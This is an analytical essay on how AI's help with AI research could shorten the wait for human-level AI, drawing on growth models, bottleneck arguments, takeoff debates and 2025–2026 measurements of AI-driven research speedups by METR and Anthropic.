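The constant 0.173 is ln 2 divided by four, which reflects the four-year halving. When *s* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the entire human community has. In the equations, *c* becomes infinite after less than five years if *s* is 1, about 11 years if it is 0.1 and about 21 years if it is 0.01, so cutting the budget a hundredfold delays that point by only about 17 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near there, but he still thought hundredfold growth very likely within the 11 years for *s* = 0.1.

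However, feedback shortens only the last part of his forecast. Before the feedback begins, ordinary progress has to cut the cost of 10,000 brain-sized machines from $100 billion to $100 million, which he expected to take 40 years. Someone also has to find a general theory of problem solving, which he estimated was one to 50 years away. He listed a machine that could usefully work on its own improvement as a milestone before the human-level machine, but he left it out of his equations.

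Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, based his date largely on the steady improvement of hardware. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and he expected the runaway to follow. He also described a feedback loop, which he called intelligence amplification, that doesn't need human-level AI. People with better computers and networks are in effect more intelligent, and can use that intelligence to build better computers and networks. He thought this was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in making people intelligent. Of these early proposals, this one does the most to bring the date forward.

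Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute (2011) made the usual condition explicit, writing that "if mere human efforts suffice to produce AI this century", a large population of fast AIs might then improve themselves in a rapid cascade. She was describing takeoff, which would follow the arrival of human-built AI.

Yudkowsky's opening claim in 2009 had the same two parts: a self-improving AI would arrive before long, and it would then rapidly become superintelligent. Aaronson disputed only the first part, and rapid improvement after the AI arrives can't make it arrive sooner. When pressed on the date, Yudkowsky didn't mention feedback and argued instead from how fast people work without help. According to Yudkowsky and Aaronson's transcript, he said that people had been building serious computers for only about 65 years, so it seemed odd to think that a hundred times as much work remained.

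To argue from feedback against a wait of "a few thousand years", Yudkowsky needed a loop that begins well below human level. His wording allowed this, since a machine might be smart enough to improve itself without matching people at everything. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he expected progress to speed up sharply once an AI understood "how to do AI theory" in the way that human researchers try to. A machine could master that one task while still being very bad at others, such as running a company. But if people have to do 90% of the work before any machine reaches that level, even instant progress afterwards shortens the wait by only 10%.

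If Kavukcuoglu is right about AI's part in Google DeepMind's recent gains, the feedback loop seems to have begun before AI reached human level. How much this speeds up AI research needs to be measured, but it is happening early enough that it can still change when human-level AI arrives.

### Returns to research

Economists have a standard model of how research effort turns into progress, and several recent studies apply it to AI. Let *A* be software efficiency, meaning the amount of AI work that a given chip can do, and let *R* be research effort. Then

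growth rate of *A* = *k* · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β),

where *k* is a constant. The exponent λ allows for crowding. If it is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress, because they duplicate one another's work and take time to coordinate. The exponent β allows for ideas becoming harder to find as the easy ones run out.

Once growth has settled down, *A* doubles λ/β times for each doubling of human research effort. This ratio is the returns parameter, *r*. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, *r* is 1.5, so doubling the effort produces 1.5 doublings of efficiency.

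Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* in the equation gives a growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ − β). With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15, and the next doubling takes 87% as long as the last. With the values reversed, *r* is 0.67 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. The dividing line is *r* = 1, where a doubling of effort leads to exactly one more doubling of effort. (Forethought uses the letter *r* for 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 in exactly the same cases.)

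The table follows ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement. In every case *A* starts at a pace that would double it in one year.

| λ | β | *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings if AI supplies the effort | Ten doublings if effort stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 87% | 5.4 years | 54 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 10 years | 89 years |
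| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 115% | 22 years | 151 years |

Most of the argument over this model is about whether *r* exceeds 1, because that decides whether progress keeps accelerating. The last two columns suggest that the threshold matters less for a date. With *r* at 0.67 progress slows down, yet feedback still cuts the time for ten doublings from about 150 years to 22. Hanson made half of this point in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, where he noted that factors can reinforce one another in a loop without growth accelerating. The other half is that such a loop can still save a great deal of time. (The comparison flatters feedback somewhat, since the number of human researchers would probably grow too.)

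The true values are uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites an estimate of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which would make each doubling take 76% as long as the last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also finds that *r* is probably above 1. A λ above 1 would mean that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. That seems wrong for people, but Solomonoff expected it of machines. In an afterthought to his paper, he wrote that a machine *n* times as large should do far more than *n* times as much science, because its parts can share everything they know, while two scientists can share only what they tell each other.

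The model has a large gap as a guide to human-level AI, because *A* measures efficiency and doesn't directly measure intelligence. Doubling *A* gives a laboratory twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. Forethought therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labor explosion, and treats it as a lower bound, because the AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. A great many tireless AI researchers would probably find the missing abilities sooner than a few thousand people would, but the equation doesn't include such discoveries.

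The model also starts with AI that can do all AI research. Such AI can shorten the wait for human-level AI only if it arrives before AI has all the other abilities required.

### Counting the same feedback twice

Past progress already includes some feedback. Tim Tyler, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, argued that Moore's law was already a process of self-improvement, because chip engineers use computers and so each generation of chips helped speed up the next. On that view, adding a separate allowance for this feedback to a forecast that extends the historical trend would count it twice.

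A measured trend already includes any speedup from the AI tools researchers were using at the time. Suppose AI tools made researchers 1.2 times as fast during the years in which a forecaster measured the trend, and better tools will eventually make them 2.4 times as fast. The forecaster should then double the trend, not multiply it by 2.4. The 2030 date that John Crox obtained from Davidson's 2023 model may count some of AI's contribution twice, because he combined growth rates measured up to 2025, when programmers were already using AI, with a model that adds AI's contribution separately. The overlap is probably small, since the tools of those years were weak and the growth rates cover a longer period.

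Forecasts can also double count in a less obvious way. If ideas get harder to find, sustaining an exponential trend takes growing effort. In the last column of the table above, efficiency would double every year at the starting pace, but ten doublings take at least 54 years because effort never grows. Vinge wrote that if engineers failed to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, hardware performance would level off and the runaway would never come. A forecaster who extends an exponential trend for 30 years has therefore already assumed that more effort will come from somewhere. As laboratories run out of people to hire and money to spend, part of AI's help will go into replacing the growth in staff and spending, and only the rest can speed up progress beyond the trend.

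Yudkowsky thought that people who extend trends usually make the opposite mistake. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts his partly hypothetical argument with Kurzweil, who expected Moore's law to continue at its usual pace even after superintelligence. Yudkowsky asked whether minds that run a million times as fast as people, and so get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, would still need 18 months to produce the next generation of chips. The 18 months reflect how fast human engineers think and work, so much faster engineers should need less time.

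Tyler and Yudkowsky can both be right, because they are talking about different feedback loops. The trend already includes the help that tools gave in the past, but it can't include AI that does the research, because such AI hardly existed while people were collecting the data.

### One machine or a whole economy

Yudkowsky's fable of the nine people in a basement illustrates the fast, local takeoff he expected, in which one AI improves itself over weeks or hours until it is far beyond everything else. Hanson also expected very fast growth once there were intelligent machines, but he thought AIs, their owners and the economy around them would all improve together.

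*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of their debate, identifies two questions on which these pictures differ. One is whether AI projects can use each other's improvements. Yudkowsky thought they mostly could not, because the many AI designs of 2008 were incompatible, so a project that pulled ahead would keep its gains and compound them. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start with many designs and then settle on a common one, which makes sharing easy. AI has since largely settled on neural networks, and an improvement in one laboratory's methods often works in another's.

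The other question is how much computing power a self-improving AI would need. Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996. If so, a small group with the right idea would need little else. But the breakthroughs since 2012 have depended on far more computing hardware than would fit in a basement. On both counts the evidence favors Hanson, though it doesn't rule out a local takeoff. A large company with its own data centers could keep its improvements secret, but that would look very different from the fable.

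Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later took up the gradual side of the argument. He argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, and will already speed up progress. As a test of this view, he predicted that world economic output, which now doubles in about 25 years, would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

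Yudkowsky answered that a small difference in a feedback loop can produce a huge difference in results. In a nuclear pile, each generation of neutrons may be 0.999 or 1.001 times the size of the last. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has practically died out and the second has grown about 22,000-fold. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he said that the pile at the University of Chicago was almost critical an hour before it became critical. "Mediocre" AI might likewise come only days before great AI.

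The analogy depends on generation time. Neutrons go through 10,000 generations in a moment, whereas a new AI model takes months. In the research model with β at 0.5, ten doublings take about ten years whether *r* is 0.999 or 1.001, and the finish times differ by less than two weeks. For the kind of jump Yudkowsky described, AI would have to find a loop that is very fast and slow to run out of improvements, or researchers would have to find an idea that makes a machine much better at research in one step. He thought the second was quite possible because, he argued, chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have far less than 10% of the human effect on the world.

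Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, so a small change could release a lot of unused potential. AI companies do select for usefulness and would not leave so large a gain unused for long. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that in some laboratories interns do much of the work while a brilliant professor solves the problems they can't. AI can similarly do a large part of research before it can do all of it. Companies already use AI to write code for its successors, which fits Christiano's view. His test about world output could still fail because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, regulation might keep useful AI out of much of the economy until very late.

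Aaronson also pictured gradual progress, with ant-level and frog-level AI as early warnings. Yudkowsky told him that AI had already passed ant level and was heading for frog level. Aaronson asked how anyone could judge that, and neither man had a good answer, which weakens the idea that these stages would serve as warnings. If Good was right that reaching lizard level is the hard part, frog-level AI would also be a sign that most of the work was done.

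Feedback brings human-level AI forward more if it builds gradually than if it starts suddenly near the end. A loop that starts early and builds slowly can shorten 1,000 years of work to about 100, while a sudden loop that starts when 90% of the work is done still leaves a wait of at least 900 years. Christiano similarly concluded that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky disagreed, calling it misleading to measure back from the arrival of superintelligence as if everyone agreed on when that would be. He said that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from today. That is a fair description of those people, but for any given amount of work left, the work still gets done sooner if AI begins to help earlier.

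## What could weaken or stall the feedback

In the growth model, AI progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the acceleration will not last, because good ideas run out and some parts of research can't be sped up. He disputes the claim that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but grants for the sake of argument that they may get close to the human level. His objections therefore apply mainly to takeoff. The obstacles he describes would delay human-level AI only if they took effect before AI reached that level.

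### Harder ideas

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked. The first fish are easy to catch, and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. For computer chips, he cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law held only because the industry kept adding researchers and money. Thorstad argues that replacing the researchers with machines would not solve this, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

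The chip figures imply a returns parameter, *r*, of about 5, far above the threshold of 1. If chips doubled in power every two years, they doubled between 21 and 22 times over those 43 years. Effort grew 18-fold, which is just over four doublings, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of chip power. Ideas did get much harder to find, but the gains grew faster than the difficulty. There was no explosion because people did the research, and their number doesn't double when chip power does.

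Thorstad also doubts that more computing power makes machines proportionally more intelligent. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion, yet few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance. These gains look linear partly because of the scale used to measure them. As Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating is also an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Thorstad's doubt also matters less for the efficiency loop, which needs more machines but doesn't need them to be more intelligent.

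Ord is more convincing when he warns against extending an accelerating curve. A well-known 1960 model of world population implied that it would become infinite by 2026, but the growth slowed instead. AI progress will also hit a ceiling somewhere, but this would prevent human-level AI only if the ceiling were below the human level. The laws of physics can't impose a ceiling that low, because human brains already reach that level. He also lists nearer ceilings, such as the best that neural networks can do or the skills that can be learned from the available training data. Either could stop progress short of human-level AI until researchers found another method.

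### Estimates of *r* for AI software

Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that the AI work obtained from a given amount of computing grows about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading laboratories grow about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is 1.07. He compares this with estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for Forethought, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

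| Estimate | Evidence | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI software | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the computing needed to run language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

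Most of the central estimates of *r* are above 1, but only one range lies wholly above it. The data are also poor, as Ho and Whitfill (2025) warn about their own figures in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of progress in algorithms that range from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to tenfold a year for everything laboratories do to improve a model. If staff grow 2.4-fold a year, *r* is about 0.5 using the first figure and about 2.7 using the second, so nobody can say with confidence whether it is above or below 1.

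Tadepalli also challenges the standard model because, in it, more researchers can make up for less ability. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks, and the number of artificial researchers never grows. For an explosion, the returns to efficiency and to capability must therefore each exceed 1.

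He puts the return on capability at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. When he drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He cautions that this isn't a 49% chance of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence. The return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws.

The capability figure may well be too high. Tadepalli derives it from METR's time horizons, assuming that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. On his figures, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Taken literally, his figures imply that after three doublings, or about 13 months at the recent pace, people would be left with only 6% of the research that now requires them. But the models in Epoch AI's office trial often failed because of poor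 judgment, which longer horizons may not fix.

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how strong the feedback must be for progress to accelerate without more staff or computing power. They calculate that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. For the recent past, they roughly estimate 9% per point, based on a fourfold speedup reported by Anthropic's engineers. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure too high, but they also think the effect of each point is growing.

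Feedback can make human-level AI arrive much sooner even when *r* is below 1, so diminishing returns are a better argument against a runaway takeoff than against human-level AI this century.

### The slowest step

Suppose a research project takes a year, and AI makes a share *s* of that year's work instant. The rest still takes 1 − *s* years, so the project goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. No improvement in the automated part can make the project go faster than that.

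| Share of the work that becomes instant | Greatest possible speedup | Time for 1,000 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 500 years |
| 80% | 5 times | 200 years |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 years |
| 99% | 100 times | 10 years |

The share is measured in time, not in tasks or lines of code. If programming takes 30% of a project's time, an AI that writes all the code instantly makes the project only 1.4 times as fast. The speedup approaches the limit only if the automated work also becomes nearly instant. If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast, the whole project goes 5.3 times as fast.

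Thorstad uses the case where 90% of research is automated to argue that one hard-to-automate step is enough to slow self-improvement. This is a good argument against an intelligence explosion within days or weeks, but it gives much weaker support to a forecast of a thousand years. Automating 90% of the work makes research ten times as fast, which would turn a thousand years into a hundred. The automated share can also grow, and automating nine-tenths of the remaining work would make research ten times as fast again.

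The formula assumes that research always contains the same steps in the same proportions. If programming took no time, researchers would probably choose projects with more programming and less of whatever was still slow. The speedup would then depend on how well programming could replace the slower steps.

### Researchers and computing power

The slow step in AI research is often an experiment, such as training a model to see whether an idea works. A thousand times as many researchers with the same chips could think harder about which experiments to run, but they couldn't run a thousand times as many experiments.

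Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a cost-minimizing laboratory will use about σ% more computing per researcher. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one eventually limits progress. When σ is zero, the laboratory needs them in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers.

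The next table shows the effect of a thousandfold increase in thinking while everything physical stays fixed. It assumes that thinking initially accounts for 70% of research, a weight that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests based on labor's share of research and development spending.

| σ | Research output after a thousandfold increase in thinking | Limit as thinking becomes unlimited |
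|---|---|---|
| 0 | No increase | No increase |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 0.89 | About 65 times | About 20,000 times |
| 1 | 126 times | None |
| 2.58 | About 560 times | None |

The row for 0.5 gives the same limit as the bottleneck formula with 70% of the work made instant.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, and the price and quantity of computing from 2014 to 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the laboratories used far more of it per employee, and from this Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58. If σ is that high, a shortage of computing would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

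Whitfill and Wu's second version assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the best current models. Such experiments have become more expensive because the models have grown faster than computing has become cheaper. This version put σ at −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. In their model, any σ below 1 rules out an explosion driven by software alone, unless ideas are so plentiful that human researchers could set off such an explosion without AI.

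Both estimates are fragile. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing, so they assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure for OpenAI in 2024 of about nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs, though the two figures may define research differently. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu changed how they priced computing, yet they describe the results as similar.

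For a date, it hardly matters whether the value is 0.89 or 1, because even 0.89 allows progress to reach thousands of times today's pace. A value of zero would make an enormous difference. The truth probably lies between Whitfill and Wu's two versions. Researchers do learn from small experiments, and an AI that was better at using them to predict the results of large experiments would need to run fewer large ones. But Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones, so the benefit of some ideas may be visible only at full size.

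Even a σ of exactly 1 makes an explosion harder. The threshold for *r* rises from 1 to the reciprocal of thinking's share of research, which is about 1.4 if the share is 70%. AI research may depend less on thinking than other research does. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models. With that share, *r* would have to exceed 3. Of the central estimates in the earlier table, only the one for language models exceeds 1.4, and none exceeds 3.

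Research from 2026 has not settled the matter. Tadepalli leaves experiments out of his model, so his 49% applies only if experiments are not the bottleneck. Cunningham and coauthors, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They propose that laboratories give randomly chosen teams more staff or computing power and measure the effect. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or computing power.

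### Verifiable and open-ended work

AI may speed up only the kinds of research that are easy to check. A computer can measure whether a new program trains a model faster, but judging whether a research question is worth asking requires experience and often takes years. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. These results are early, and the team plans to repeat the test as models improve.

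Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause growth spurts. If training depends on two processes and AI improves only one, the other soon accounts for almost all of the total cost, and progress stalls. Some improvements also reach a limit quickly. A program that already gets half of the possible performance from its chips can at most double in speed.

They also describe a stranger possibility, in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms but improves little at anything else. This is a more serious problem for human-level AI than most of the other objections, because the definition covers roughly every intellectual task, including open-ended ones. Laboratories could see very rapid gains in efficiency and still lack a machine that can run a small company sensibly. The best reply is that narrow research might discover a method that helps everywhere, such as a way for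 models to learn from far fewer examples. That is plausible, but nobody knows how soon it would happen.

Data could also slow the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that most progress attributed to algorithms has come from better data. Removing bad text from a training set works only once, but laboratories can keep creating new practice problems for models, and AI can help write them. This should work better for mathematics than for management, where collecting results takes time and involves real people.

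### Factories, hospitals and public consent

A shortage of computing power would matter less if laboratories could quickly build more chips. Thorstad replies that better hardware requires mining, factories and a great deal of energy, and that nobody can speed all of this up thousands of times overnight. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects faster technological progress to make industry expand rapidly as well. Both can be right, because the expansion would have to begin with today's machines and construction crews, so the first round would take years even if later rounds were much faster.

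Local opposition can also stop companies from building data centers. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over the previous three years were worth $85 billion. Some of that capacity will presumably be built elsewhere, but if AI progress needs ever more computing, this opposition slows it directly.

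Kapoor and colleagues think the speed of human and organizational change, more than AI's capabilities, will determine how fast AI transforms the world. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. They regard this as the start of the analysis, since the next question is whether trials could be made faster too. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes endanger people.

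Slow adoption does not imply that human-level AI is far away, and Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. A human-level machine could exist in a laboratory for decades before most hospitals trusted it. Slow adoption would delay human-level AI mainly through the money loop, because companies that sell less AI can buy fewer chips. It could also limit data if AI has to learn a job by doing it and few employers are willing to let it try.

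### Adding up the delays

Most of these obstacles would delay human-level AI by years or decades. Suppose someone expects it in 30 years, but every obstacle then occurs, one after another. Laboratories wait 10 years for power stations and chip factories, 20 for a successor to today's chip-printing technology, 20 for a new idea to mature and 20 for enough data on open-ended work. Governments then impose a 20-year pause. Including the original 30 years, the total is 120 years, although several of these delays would surely overlap. Reaching 1,000 years this way would take nearly fifty consecutive 20-year delays.

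A gradual slowdown is also unlikely to produce a wait that long. Suppose that 30 years of work remain at today's pace. If the pace halves every 20 years, all future progress adds up to only 29 years' worth, and human-level AI never arrives. If the pace halves every 22 years, it arrives after about 92 years. Human-level AI would arrive after more than 1,000 years only if the halving time were almost exactly 20.8 years.

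The growth model allows a wait of more than a thousand years if research effort never grows, AI adds nothing to it and ideas get harder to find quickly. In the steepest of the earlier examples, β is 0.6 and efficiency starts at a pace that would double it in a year. If human-level AI needs 15 doublings, reaching it with constant research effort takes about 1,230 years, and by the end efficiency is growing at about a five-hundredth of its original rate. If AI supplies the effort, the same 15 doublings take about 50 years, even though *r* is only 0.67. Even weak feedback removes nearly all of the wait, so for it to last a thousand years, something would have to keep both people and machines from increasing the effort for many centuries.

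The other way to get such a long wait is to assume that an enormous amount of work remains. If 5,000 years of work remain and AI can never take over more than half of it, the wait is at least 2,500 years. But that forecast depends on the 5,000-year estimate, and Aaronson gave no such estimate in his arguments that the task is difficult.

A large war could stop progress for a while. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and destroying their factories would set AI back badly. But many engineers would survive, along with the published research and many existing chips, so rebuilding would probably take years or decades, not centuries.

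The collapse of industrial society would be a much worse setback, but people went from the first steam-powered factories to large language models in roughly 250 years. Survivors might take longer the second time because the most accessible coal and oil would be gone. Still, the delay would reach a thousand years only if they failed to recover for most of that period or collapsed repeatedly. If humanity died out, human-level AI would never arrive, which is a different forecast from a late arrival.

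A lasting ban could also stall the feedback, if every country capable of building advanced AI enforced it for longer than almost any government has survived. Enforcement would become harder as computing got cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in 50 years. A ban on large training runs would therefore fail long before a thousand years had passed, unless it also stopped people from improving chips.

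## How much AI now speeds up AI research

AI already does much of the work in the laboratories that build it, so people can try to measure how much it now speeds up its own development. Three quantities are easy to confuse. Worker productivity is how much one person gets done. Research output is how much a whole laboratory discovers with its staff, AI systems and computing power. The rate of improvement is how fast the laboratory's models get better, which also depends on the size of its training runs.

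AI usually speeds up individual workers more than it speeds up the improvement of AI models. If AI doubles a programmer's coding speed, and coding is half her job, she finishes the whole job 1.33 times as fast. If her experiments still take as long to run, the laboratory speeds up by less. The rate at which its models improve rises by even less, because part of their progress comes from bigger training runs, which faster coding doesn't affect. A forecast of human-level AI depends on that rate, but the best experiments have measured individual workers.

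### What developers believed and what METR measured

METR ran the best-known of these experiments in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR researcher Kwa (2026) recalls that the developers nevertheless thought AI had made them about 20% faster. METR (2025) considered the finding that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" much more robust than the slowdown itself.

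The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, and METR began a second trial that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), while the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

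METR thinks both figures are probably too low, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI tended to drop out. Some developers refused to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took. METR is now redesigning the study, because such trials get harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

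### From lines of code to research

Laboratories have other data on their own staff. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa tried to work out what it implies for research. In his simplest model,

researcher's output = code^β × other work^(1 − β),

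where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half and other work stays the same, eight times the code gives √8, or 2.8 times the output.

The result depends little on how well code substitutes for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would move their time away from coding, so they could produce eight times the code only if AI made coding enormously faster, which would free a lot of time for other work. If it is a good substitute, they would code nearly all day, and a smaller speedup would explain the same eightfold rise.

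To estimate the speedup for a whole laboratory from the speedup for one researcher, Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Under this rule, research output grows with labor to the power 0.55 and computing to the power 0.45, so 2.8 times the labor with the same computing gives 1.8 times the research. The table applies the same formulas to the two earlier quarters for which Kwa gives figures.

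| Quarter | Code per person, compared with 2021–2024 | One researcher's output | Laboratory's research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Spring 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

All of this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for a middle value in that range lowers Kwa's estimate for one researcher to about 2. People also write code they would never have bothered with before, some of it barely useful. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

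Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure in a March 2026 survey, with a median of four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would make AI as valuable to Anthropic as having its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. The article calls a gain of that size very unlikely. People can honestly arrive at such a number by estimating how long their current work would take without AI. This overstates the gain because, as *My picture of the present in AI* points out, they have shifted toward tasks where AI is especially helpful, many of them less valuable, and would be doing other work without it.

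### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR directly assessed how fast Anthropic is improving its models and published its assessment on November 5, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the work. From August 12 to October 29, METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, studied internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models itself.

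The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent pace, compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
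| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic made progress at 1.9 times the old pace. The interval around that figure is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the error in each model's score. The wider range comes largely from changing an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The team was not unanimous about the overall judgment, which applies only to well-specified tasks.

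METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that part of its apparent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, and 1.4 could then be the misleading figure. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's progress was fairly slow before late 2025, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

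The unreleased models strengthen the case that the change of pace is real, because they make it hard to explain recent progress as a single jump. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and no lasting change of pace.

A faster pace can have causes other than feedback. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. That acceleration was about as large as the one at Anthropic, and a new training method is enough to explain it. METR's earlier period falls almost entirely after that change, so the new acceleration is in addition to it and needs a separate explanation.

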